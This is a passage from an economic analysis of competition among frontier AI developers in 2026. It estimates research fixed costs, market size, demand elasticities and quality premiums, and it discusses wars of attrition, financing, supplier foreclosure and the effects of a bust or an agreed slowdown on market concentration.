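The low estimate is half of this, or $6.5 billion of research computing. At the rates of progress discussed above, a developer with half the leader's budget trails by three or four months, so it is still at the frontier if the window is six months. OpenAI spent only about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, and Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing of every kind in the first nine months of that year. Neither figure is a safe guide to 2026, when their rivals were spending much more, but together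 they suggest that $6.5 billion is a sensible minimum for a developer willing to trail a little.

The high estimate uses computing spending from the third quarter and keeps staff and data spending at the first-half level. If serving customers again cost 15 per cent of revenue, $7.4 billion of the quarter's computing spending went to other uses, or $29.6 billion at an annual rate.

| Yearly cost ($ billion) | Low | Middle | High |
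|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Experiments, failed runs and other research computing | 5.8 | 11.7 | 26.6 |
| Staff, data and training environments | 3.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Total F | 9.7 | 19.4 | 36.0 |

OpenAI's plans suggest that the high estimate is plausible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. About half of its computing went to research in 2025, and the same share in 2026 would cost about $25 billion. The 2024 share was nearer three-quarters, which would cost about $37 billion. If OpenAI also spends as much as Anthropic on staff and data, its F would be between $31 billion and $43 billion.

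The middle estimate seems the best figure for what a developer needs to spend, rather than what the richest ones choose to spend. It could be too low, because it leaves out the $4.9 billion Anthropic spent in six months on everything other than research and serving customers. Including all of that would raise F to about $29 billion a year, but spending on sales staff and many other overheads grows with sales. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the research was meant to win a bigger market later, and a developer could drop it without immediately falling behind. A company with its own chips, such as Google, may spend less on the same research.

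Because the number of firms in the free-entry formula depends on the square root of F, the low estimate allows 1.9 times as many firms as the high one in a market of the same size.

All three estimates are for 2026 and will probably soon be out of date. If Anthropic spends the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and research takes the same share of computing as in the first half of 2026, research computing alone will cost about $52 billion that year. The share should fall if sales keep growing, since serving customers will take more of the capacity. Even if the share fell by half, research computing would cost $26 billion, twice as much as in the middle estimate.

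## What must be known about demand?

Frontier developers' combined revenue, the S of the entry models, was running at roughly $130 billion to $150 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the uncertainty is about Google's revenue. The entry models also require estimates of how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper, how many customers a developer loses by raising its price, and how much extra buyers will pay for a better AI model (the quality premium, which determines β). Researchers have estimated all three, but never from a clean experiment, and the quality premium is the least certain.

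### How large is the market?

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue in the third quarter was $108 billion at an annual rate. That figure needs several corrections before it can be used as S.

Anthropic's figure includes the fees that cloud providers keep when they sell Claude. S should exclude these fees because Anthropic cannot spend them on training. If 40 per cent of Anthropic's sales went through cloud providers that kept a quarter of the money (both invented figures), S would be about $7 billion smaller.

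The bundled sales that Pejic describes make Google's AI revenue harder to estimate. If Google adds Gemini to its office software and charges $2 more per user, its AI revenue is at least $2 per user. It is higher if some customers would have left without Gemini, but nobody outside Google can observe whether they would have. The table uses the same assumption as before, $5 billion to $10 billion a quarter.

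Payments between AI firms are easy to count twice. A programming tool that collects $100 from a customer and pays $60 of it to Anthropic adds $60 to S, but adding up the two companies' revenues gives $160. S also excludes chip rent, such as the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, because that is one of Anthropic's costs.

| Correction to $108 billion | Change in S ($ billion a year) | Effect on N in the square-root formula (per cent) |
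|---|---|---|
| Count Anthropic's cloud sales net of fees | −7 | −3 |
| Add Google | +20 to +40 | +9 to +17 |
| Add all other developers, at 5 per cent of the total | +7 | +3 |
| Include SpaceX's chip rent by mistake | +15 | +7 |
| Use the year to September instead of the latest quarter | −40 to −50 | −21 to −27 |

In Menlo Ventures' survey, other developers account for the remaining 5 per cent of American business API spending. This figure probably understates the Chinese developers, who also sell in China.

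The choice of period matters more than any other correction. If each company's revenue rose every quarter, the two together had revenue of between $58 billion and $68 billion in the 12 months to September. The middle estimate of F, $19.4 billion, comes from Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, so comparing it with third-quarter revenue overstates how many firms the market can support.

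Estimates of what buyers spend are larger. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, the analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI received at most about $48 billion in that period. Azhar's figure also includes what companies pay for applications such as the programming tool Cursor, and only part of that money reaches model developers.

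The broadest estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026). It asked firms what they planned to spend on AI in 2026, got an average of $2,068 per employee, and multiplied that by private employment to reach $280 billion. This is a reasonable measure of how much American business is investing in AI, but it is far too large for S.

Estimates of growth vary even more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue was four to six times its level a year earlier. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed planned to increase spending per employee by about 50 per cent. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* puts the growth of paid revenue on OpenRouter at 10- to 30-fold a year. Developers' own revenue is the right basis for S, since OpenRouter's growth includes customers who used to buy elsewhere.

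### Why sales figures do not reveal demand

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, plotted each model's price against its use. On average, a model that was 10 per cent cheaper was used only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. This relationship is unlikely to show how demand responds to price, because if it did, any developer could double its prices and lose less than 5 per cent of its usage, and every developer would do so.

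The line relating sales to price across models is nearly flat because better models cost more and also attract more buyers. Suppose one model costs $1 and sells 100 units, while a better one costs $4 and also sells 100. The better model might still lose half its sales at $5, even though comparing the two suggests that price doesn't matter. Measuring that effect requires a change in the better model's price while its quality and its rivals stay the same.

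The reason for a price change matters too. A developer that cuts its price because a rival released a better model may still lose sales, which makes buyers appear to prefer high prices. A price change is useful for measuring demand when its cause is unrelated to demand, such as a rise in one supplier's electricity bill or a developer's decision to charge some randomly chosen customers more.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* looked for such a change in January 2025, when DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of rivals' prices, but the rivals barely changed their list prices. The same calculation gave similar results for every other eight-week period, and the result for the DeepSeek period was in the middle of the range, so the calculation was picking up ordinary price differences between models.

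An outage at one supplier is a more promising natural experiment. It works like an enormous temporary price rise, and the traffic each rival gains shows which one customers consider next best. But the researcher has to know who was using the service. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, followed automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain and found no detectable fall in their trading when an AI supplier went down. These traders act within milliseconds and a call to a cloud model takes seconds, so they were probably not using AI to trade.

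A short outage also mainly shows how customers who already have an account with another developer respond. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 lasted longer. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the ban's effects on software projects that another AI tool, GitHub Copilot, could and could not help with. The effects were similar, so the study found no evidence that Italian programmers switched to Copilot in large numbers. ChatGPT had few rivals then, so the result might be very different now. Even a perfect outage study would show what all customers do without a product, but a developer setting its price needs to know about the few who would leave over a small increase.

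### Does cheaper AI increase total spending?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity of total use is −1, a price cut leaves total spending, S, unchanged, as the Cournot model with a fixed S assumes. If it is −0.5, a 20 per cent price cut reduces S by 11 per cent. If it is −1.5, the same cut raises S by 12 per cent.

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because many companies host the same model and charge different prices for it. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and token counts on OpenRouter in 2025. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of demand of −0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model gave −1.08, and controlling for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's daily fluctuations gave −1.11.

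A host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains about 12 per cent more tokens. Some of that gain comes from other hosts, so total AI use must respond less to price than a single host's sales do. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

That conclusion is probably right for a period of days, but −1.11 looks too small to describe how hosts compete. A seller facing that elasticity would maximize profit with a margin of 1/1.11, or 90 per cent, which is hard to believe when a host may have as many as twenty rivals selling the same model. Daily data probably miss customers who take weeks to move. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from the software rather than from customers.

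Over several years, the price elasticity of total use could well exceed one. Demirer and colleagues accept that companies may take a long time to decide whether to use AI at all. The enormous growth in use since 2023 doesn't show how much use responds to price, because models improved while prices fell.

### How many customers does a price rise lose?

For competition between developers, the most detailed estimates are in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. It explains the token shares of 261 versions of paid models, week by week from February 2024 to May 2026, with the equation

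ln(sᵢ/s₀) = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢ + other features

Here sᵢ is a model's share of tokens, s₀ is the share of free and minor models, kᵢ is capability and pᵢ is price. If a developer with a total share s raises all its prices by 1 per cent, it loses about λ(1 − s) per cent of its tokens. The table applies several estimates of λ to a developer with 27 per cent of the market.

| How the study estimates λ | λ | Tokens lost after a 10 per cent price rise (per cent) |
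|---|---|---|
| Comparing models with different prices | 0.69 | 5 |
| Following models whose list price changed | 0.87 | 6 |
| Working back from developers' profit margins | 1.87 | 12 |
| Working back from the price of extra capability | 2.05 | 13 |

The first two estimates are probably too low. A developer that sold only 5 or 6 per cent fewer tokens after a 10 per cent price rise would have higher revenue and lower running costs, so it would keep raising its price. Expensive models presumably have advantages that the study doesn't measure, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are.

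The margin method assumes that developers already charge the most profitable price. A developer that keeps its price low to win customers has a thinner margin, which makes buyers look more price-sensitive than they are. The true λ is likely between 0.9 and 1.9, but that is a wide range, and these customers chose a platform built for switching.

They also take time to respond. The study estimates that half of the eventual change in a model's share takes five and a half weeks.

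Most of the business an ageing model loses goes to other developers. The median frontier model still on sale after a year had lost 91 per cent of the token share it held in its fourth week. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third.

This seems to contradict what Demirer and colleagues found in the releases they studied, where a new Claude model mostly replaced the old one. But the two results cover different periods. Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that use of an improved model stabilises within a few weeks, so a 20-day comparison captures much of the effect of one release, but a leading model faces between 48 and 74 comparable releases from rivals over its life.

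### Two price trends

The price of a fixed capability has fallen quickly, while the price of the best model has gone up and down. Du records that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $15 for o1 in late 2024. GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August 2025. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative September 2026 prices of $5 for a frontier model and $0.20 for a small one, within the range suppliers were charging.

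The most careful study of the price of a fixed level of capability is Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 test scores. It estimates what a given capability cost each month, whichever model supplied it. Following each model's own price shows a fall of only 7 per cent a year, because developers seldom reprice a model after release.

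| Measure | Period | Change per year (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| List price of a fixed capability (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | −40 |
| The same, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | February 2024 to October 2026 | −71 |
| Average list price (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | +7 |
| Average price paid (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | February 2024 to October 2026 | −17 |
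| Models under $0.50 (Du) | 2022 to 2026 | −47 |
| Models from $0.50 to $5 (Du) | 2020 to 2025 | −36 |
| Models over $5 (Du) | 2024 to 2026 | −18 |

Zhu's estimate of a 40 per cent decline could be anywhere from 29 to 59 per cent, depending on how one treats errors in the capability scale and which tests one trusts. The decline came in steps when cheap new models arrived, and Zhu found no decline between January and July 2026. Zhu's data also don't show that the price of a completed task fell, since newer models may use more tokens to finish one.

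The lowest price of a given capability has fallen much faster. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. That is the relevant figure for a buyer who never needs anything better, but few buyers stay with the same capability for two years.

Du's three tiers are a poor guide to either trend because Du defines them by price. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, but at $1.25 it belongs in the middle tier. Any model priced below $5 drops out of the flagship tier, so that tier's prices cannot fall below $5. The exponential curve fitted to the flagship tier also explains only 3 per cent of the variation.

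The two trends mean that a frontier developer can keep its prices up only by replacing its models. If it stopped, it would be selling a capability whose price falls by 40 per cent or more in a typical year.

### How much will buyers pay for a better model?

One way to measure the quality premium is to look at how much business stays with an expensive model when a cheaper one is available. In programming on OpenRouter in October and November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 30 times as much per token as DeepSeek's most popular model and handled about a tenth as many tokens. The demand equation gives the price ratio at which the two would handle equal amounts:

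(price ratio) × (token ratio)^(1/λ)

If λ is 2, buyers would divide their tokens equally between Opus and DeepSeek with Opus at nearly 10 times DeepSeek's price, but if λ is 0.69, Opus could be only about 1.1 times the price. So the same sales are consistent with a large premium or almost none, depending on how sensitive buyers are to price.

Larger companies seem to pay more for quality or reassurance. In Menlo Ventures' survey, closed models cost about 5.6 times as much per token as open-weight models but handled about four times as many tokens. By the same calculation, the two would be used equally if closed models cost between 12 and 46 times as much. Some of that premium is for security, support and familiar contracts, and a developer cannot raise that part simply by training a better model.

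Finding β requires the premium per unit of capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates θ at 2.74 per standard deviation of capability across models, and the best models improve by about one standard deviation a year. Dividing θ by λ gives the increase in log price that offsets one standard deviation of extra capability. Zhu estimates the premium directly from list prices, on a similar but not identical scale.

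The remaining step is the cost of extra capability. Suppose spending on training grows 3.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, the rates cited earlier. Effective resources then grow 18.6-fold while capability rises by 1.03 standard deviations. If each doubling of effective resources adds the same amount of capability, a developer that doubles its spending today gains 0.24 standard deviations. β is therefore

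β = ln(18.6) ÷ (1.03 × premium per standard deviation)

| Source of the premium | Price multiple for one standard deviation | β |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, latest prices, most cautious method | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Zhu, latest prices, ignoring errors in measured capability | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, λ = 2.05 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, λ = 0.69 | 53 | 0.7 |

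The last row is hard to believe, since it means that buyers would pay 53 times as much for a year's progress. Zhu found signs that six of the tests behind the capability scale had leaked into models' training data. Leaving those tests out lowers the estimated premium and would raise β to around 9. Sutton's formula gives one firm when β is 0.7 and six when it is 9. If efficiency grew more slowly, with costs halving every eight months, every β in the table would be about a quarter lower.

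Du's data allow a rough check. Across 18 models, a 1 per cent higher training cost went with a 0.43 per cent higher price, which implies a β of 2.3. When Du compared only models from the same supplier, the price difference fell to 0.13 per cent and the implied β rose to 7.8, but only 12 models remained. Both values of β fall within the range above and do not narrow it.

The premium for capability may be shrinking. In Zhu's data, one more standard deviation of capability multiplied the price by about 3.5 in the earliest prices and by 1.9 in the latest. The other study's θ fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. A smaller premium means a higher β and room for more firms. However, leaked tests could explain part of the decline in Zhu's data, because they make newer models look better than they are.

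The decline may not continue. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes that a model is useless to a buyer until it reaches that buyer's minimum quality. The value of an improvement then depends on how many more buyers find the model useful, so β can fall again when models become good enough for a large new group of tasks.

### How much do buyers differ?

A single β also hides large differences between uses. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates θ separately for twelve uses, with OpenRouter data from April 2024 to May 2025. The second column below gives the effect of one extra standard deviation of capability on a model's tokens, relative to free and minor models.

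| Use | Tokens multiplied by | Weeks for a frontier model to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 | 9 |
| Role-play | 9 | 29 |
| Finance | 9 | 19 |
| Translation | 6 | no decline in the first year |
| Legal work | 5 | 22 |
| Trivia | 2 | 37 |

The multiples are rough, but the difference between programming and trivia is far too large to be due to chance. Programming accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified tokens, so platform-wide estimates of the premium mostly describe programmers. If AI's growth comes from office work that needs less capability, the average premium will fall even if programmers' preferences stay the same.

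The prices users pay don't closely match the importance of their work. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 users doing search-engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those doing legal work paid $0.16, slightly less than translators paid. Perhaps the legal users mainly needed a model to read long documents cheaply.

Many buyers do not want the best model. In December 2025, nine-tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on a general index, when the best model scored above 0.7. Frontier models have a larger share of spending than of tokens, but some of S still goes to models that a cheaper follower could replace. If only half of a $140 billion market came from buyers who insist on the latest capability, frontier developers would have $70 billion to share, and the square-root formula would give 29 per cent fewer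 developers.

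## Who can finance frontier development, and who gives up first?

The free-entry formula assumes that any developer able to earn back its fixed cost, F, can raise the money in advance. Investors sometimes refuse, so a market can end up with fewer developers than it could support. It can also end up with too many, because some backers have other reasons to pay, such as protecting a search engine or selling chips. With S at $140 billion and F at $19.4 billion, the formula allows for two developers in late 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all spending as if they intend to stay, and several others have not given up.

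If the formula is roughly right, at least one developer will eventually have to leave the market. Which one leaves first depends on how long each can bear losses and whether it has a reason to bear them.

### Waiting for the other firm to quit

Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Two firms each lose L a year while both stay. Once one quits, the other has a market worth V to itself. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm quits at random at a steady yearly rate h. Staying a little longer costs L per year and brings a chance h per year of winning V, so a firm is indifferent between staying and leaving when

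hV = L, or h = L/V

The firm would never leave if its rival were more likely to quit than this, and would leave at once if its rival were less likely to quit.

If each firm loses $10 billion a year (L) and the prize is worth $200 billion (V), each quits at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The contest ends when either firm quits, so it ends at a rate of 10 per cent a year and lasts ten years on average. The chance that both firms are still competing after ten years is 37 per cent. Each firm loses $100 billion on average, so their combined losses on average equal the value of the prize.

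| Yearly loss per firm ($ billion) | Prize ($ billion) | Each firm's quitting rate (per cent a year) | Average years until one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 40 | 200 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 44 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 11 |

The loss in the last row is based on OpenAI's operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). The $1 trillion prize is hypothetical, but it is less than investors already think Anthropic is worth. Firms can therefore keep taking even enormous losses for a decade if they believe the prize is large enough.

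A firm gives up more readily if it can sell its staff and models. If the loser receives $100 billion, winning a $200 billion prize is worth only $100 billion more than losing. Ignoring interest, each firm then quits at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and the average wait until one of them quits halves to five years. The 2024 deals in which large companies hired whole teams from smaller developers probably led to earlier exits.

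The formula gives implausible results when the firms differ, because each firm's quitting rate has to make its *rival* indifferent between staying and quitting. If one firm loses $40 billion a year, the other loses $2 billion and the prize is $200 billion, the heavy loser quits at 1 per cent a year and the light loser at 20 per cent. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, get a more sensible result by assuming that each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. Firms with higher costs then leave sooner, and each year the rival stays is further evidence that its costs are low. Some firms may also be profitable even if both stay, and those never leave. Allowing for that possibility narrows the outcome to a single equilibrium.

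A large reported loss alone doesn't show that a developer is the high-cost firm. L is only the cost of staying in the market, and part of OpenAI's loss comes from spending on growth that it could give up.

### The long purse

Suppose now that the firms can no longer pay indefinitely. Each loses $10 billion a year, one has $50 billion, the other has $100 billion, and both know this. The poorer firm will run out of money after five years. Shortly before then, the richer firm will certainly stay, because it needs to bear only a few more weeks of losses to win. The poorer firm cannot win by holding out that long, so it has no reason to hold out for four years either, and it does best to leave immediately. The richer firm then wins without spending its money. A firm can therefore benefit from raising far more than it needs, even if it never spends the money.

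A developer's funds are seldom fixed, because it can ask investors for more. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why investors may refuse after a run of losses. Investors cannot fully observe a firm's profits, so they discipline its managers by threatening to stop funding the firm after a bad year. This threat gives a richer rival a reason to cause a bad year, since the firm could then lose its funding.

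Suppose a rival can cut its prices at a cost of $4 billion, which raises a firm's chance of a bad year from 30 to 70 per cent. If a bad year always ends the firm's funding, and its exit is worth $20 billion to the rival, the expected gain from the price cut is 0.4 × $20 billion = $8 billion, more than it costs. The firm's investors can deter the cut by being more patient. If they withdraw after only 40 per cent of bad years, the rival's expected gain falls to $3.2 billion, less than the cut costs. The drawback is that the firm's managers then have less to fear from poor results.

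OpenAI seems to be the kind of firm this theory describes, since it needs outside money and has rivals with more money. But OpenAI has also been cutting prices, and The Straits Times credits the company's recovery in 2026 partly to "aggressive price cuts". A developer that expected investors to leave after bad results would be unlikely to worsen its results by cutting prices, so OpenAI presumably thinks its backers are patient or care more about growth.

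### Where the money comes from

The developers of late 2026 differ more in their sources of money than in their technology.

| Main source | Developer | Money available | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from other businesses | Google, Meta | Operating profits of $112 billion and $69 billion in 2024 | Model-building not reported separately |
| Public shareholders | Anthropic | $122 billion before its offering, plus about $119.5 billion raised | Operating loss of $0.6 billion in the third quarter |
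| Public shareholders | xAI, within SpaceX | $75 billion raised by SpaceX in June | Grok has lost most of its OpenRouter users |
| Private rounds | OpenAI | First $11 billion of a new round | Operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share pay |
| Parent companies or the state | Several Chinese developers | Mostly undisclosed | Small research budgets where accounts exist |

The profit figures for Google and Meta come from their annual reports and are two years old. Both companies have since spent heavily on data centres, and Google's plan in June to raise $80 billion suggests that its profits do not cover everything it wants to build. Still, its 2024 profit would cover the middle estimate of F nearly six times over. Google also has its search business to protect. If leaving AI would cost it $20 billion a year in search profits, it could sensibly run Gemini at an annual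 loss of almost that much indefinitely. Google is therefore a good candidate for the firm that never quits in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

Published totals for Anthropic's offering differ because they count different things. The company sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (2026) includes a concurrent private sale, which brought the total to $107.3 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%* (2026) gives $93.5 billion for the public part at closing. This is 15 per cent above the first figure, a difference that matches the usual size of the option that lets banks sell extra shares. Adding the $26 billion private sale brings the total to $119.5 billion.

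Anthropic already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, Tully reports, so it ended November with roughly $240 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since its last accounts. Its operations also generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half. The official loss for that half was $80 billion, but this is a poor guide to how long Anthropic can last, because almost all of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

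If Anthropic's revenue fell by half, to $34 billion a year, and it could not cancel or sublet any of the capacity in its long computing contracts, the payments due would exceed its revenue by $37 billion in the first year and by about $83 billion a year after that. The $240 billion would then last about three and a half years, or less after paying staff.

OpenAI's accounts are harder to compare. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that the $10.9 billion loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, and that neither figure measures the cash OpenAI used. Including share-based pay, the loss is $13.5 billion, or 24 times Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, the same ratio Pejic gives. OpenAI's loss remained large but fell relative to revenue, from $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, excluding share-based pay.

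OpenAI has put off a public listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The $11 billion it has received so far would cover its adjusted loss for about one quarter of the year. Pejic thinks it is in a "down-round trap" because public investors would value it below $1.25 trillion, and a listing would therefore raise too little and damage its reputation.

To raise $50 billion, about a year's losses at the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would have to sell 3.8 per cent of itself at a $1.25 trillion valuation, or 7.4 per cent at half that valuation. Its owners could tolerate either. The danger is that a low price would persuade investors that OpenAI was the high-cost firm, and they might then refuse to buy at any price. Investors in Bolton and Scharfstein's model behave this way, but nobody can tell in advance whether OpenAI's will.

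AiSeek's *Anthropic raises $81.3bn in IPO at $83 a share* (2026) reports SpaceX's $75 billion, which xAI has to share with rockets and satellites. The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX makes it easier for SpaceX to keep its data centres, but also to stop training Grok.

Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, while Alibaba and Tencent pay for their models with money from their other businesses. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, has taken money from city governments' investment funds. These backers may want cheap AI for their own products, or a national supply of it, more than they want V. Following the leaders is also cheap enough to sustain. Zhipu spent $216 million on research computing in the year that Denain and Wu studied, which a determined government could pay almost indefinitely. Such firms can keep prices low and outlast the leaders.

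### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought the $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's private sale, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026). Anthropic buys computing power from Google and uses Nvidia's chips, so part of the money will return to those two investors as revenue.

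A supplier may therefore be willing to make an investment that nobody else would. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends all the money on the company's chips. If 70 per cent of the chip price is profit, the company earns back $7 billion and has paid a net $3 billion for its shares. It gets this discount only if it could not have sold the same chips to someone else. In the autumn of 2026, when computing was scarce, it probably could have, so the real discount was much smaller. In a slump the discount would be real, and suppliers might keep a developer in business so that their factories stay busy.

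Chip companies also have a reason to want several developers, since a single developer could bargain hard over chip prices. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. None of the three earns most of its money from selling access to a frontier model.

A supplier that competes with its customer is in a more awkward position. It may be tempted by what economists call foreclosure, which means using control of something that rivals need to shut them out. In Besanson's model of a developer that competes with its own customers' applications, giving them worse service pays when

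αms₀[(1 − s₀) + s] > pρη/q

The left side is the gain from drawing away rivals' customers. Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model's service, m is the provider's margin on its own application, s₀ is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue at risk, where p is what a rival pays, ρ is the chance that it stays, η is how strongly that chance depends on service, and q is the quality of service it gets. A provider is therefore most tempted to degrade service when its own application is very profitable and rivals pay little for access.

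Besanson uses the model to rank companies and puts Google first, with a gap in service quality of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula cannot produce that number. The gap equals the left side minus the right, divided by a cost parameter that Besanson sets to 1. With the values given for Google (α = 0.8, m = 0.4 and twenty rivals), the left side is at most 0.084 for any market shares. The ranking therefore deserves little weight, but the trade-off is sound.

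The same trade-off applies to a cloud company that sells computing to a rival developer, although Besanson doesn't model this case. Suppose Google sells Anthropic $20 billion of computing a year at a 30 per cent margin, for a profit of $6 billion. Suppose also that giving Anthropic slower service would move $5 billion of yearly sales from Claude to Gemini, and that Google would keep 80 per cent of this, or $4 billion. If Anthropic responded by moving a quarter of its orders elsewhere, Google would lose $1.5 billion of its computing profit and be $2.5 billion ahead overall. If Anthropic moved all of its orders, Google would lose the full $6 billion and be $2 billion behind.

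Google's stake in Anthropic changes this calculation. If Google owned 10 per cent of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a 7 per cent loss of sales cut Anthropic's value by the same proportion, the stake would lose about $11 billion, more than four years of the gain. Owning part of a rival gives a supplier a reason to treat that rival well, but for the same reason the supplier may compete less hard against it.

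Long contracts, by contrast, weaken a customer's bargaining position, because a customer that has promised to pay can't threaten to leave. In Besanson's two-period model, a provider serves everyone well at first, then lets service slip once customers have built their systems around it, until they barely prefer to stay. Anthropic has some protection because it buys from several suppliers. But when chips are scarce, a cloud company can hurt the developers it supplies just by serving its own models first, without sabotaging their service.

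Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic favoured its own programming tool over rivals built on Claude. Microsoft is a better test, because it had invested heavily in OpenAI and could have steered its office software customers towards it. Instead, Microsoft made Claude available in its Copilot products and invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Competition from other suppliers seems to have mattered more than the incentive to exclude a supplier, at least while customers were still choosing.

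Besanson also models a developer that keeps its best AI model for selected partners, and argues that ordinary competition does not erode the resulting profits, which last until the developer chooses to release the model. This seems too strong, because if rivals can build something comparable in 6 to 12 months, as Anthropic said they might in the case of Mythos, the advantage lasts only that long. Besanson does accept that a restricted release can benefit society if the model is dangerous.

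### Would a bust leave the largest firms larger?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, recounts how the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in the crash of 1873 led to the bankruptcy of more than a hundred American railroads and a five-year depression. The opinion article *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now* gives a more recent precedent, noting that the American banks thought "too big to fail" are larger now than before the 2008 crisis.

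A slump could concentrate the market among firms with long purses, because it lowers revenue for everyone and makes investors cautious at the same time. The firms that survive are those that do not need to raise money, and they can then hire the losers' staff and buy their data centres cheaply. American merger guidelines make some allowance for buying a failing competitor when no buyer less harmful to competition exists.

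Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, argues that utilities and infrastructure funds could benefit from a crash like the one in fibre-optic networks after the late 1990s. Many investors would be ruined, but these buyers could acquire the assets cheaply. If they then rented the capacity to anyone who pays, the crash would make it cheaper for new developers to enter the market.

We can compare the two effects using the formula. If S falls from $140 billion to $70 billion while F stays at $19.4 billion, the market has room for one developer instead of two. If the slump also halves the price of computing, F falls to about $12.9 billion and there is room for two again. Cheaper computing could therefore offset much of the slump's effect, but only for developers that aren't bound by contracts at the old price.

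So Wheeler's argument is more convincing for Google than for "the largest firms" in general. Anthropic sells more AI than OpenAI and has far more cash, but a collapse in demand would hurt it badly because of its spending commitments. Firms with large profits from outside AI are best placed to absorb others.

Governments may rescue the losers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the stock market rests on investors' hopes for AI, which would put politicians under pressure to help. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare to refuse bailouts. Expecting a rescue would itself prolong the war of attrition, because a firm has little reason to quit if it thinks the state will cover its losses.

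### Would an agreed slowdown protect incumbents?

In July 2026 more than a thousand people working in AI asked the American government for a way to slow AI development. Their reason was safety, but critics soon objected that a slowdown would also benefit the leading companies. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the worry that a slowdown would consolidate these companies' power while many others are trying to catch up. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* calls Senator Sanders's proposed pause a "regulatory moat". The economist Francesco Bianchi, quoted by The Executive Brief, finds it convenient that a market leader would ask to freeze the status quo.

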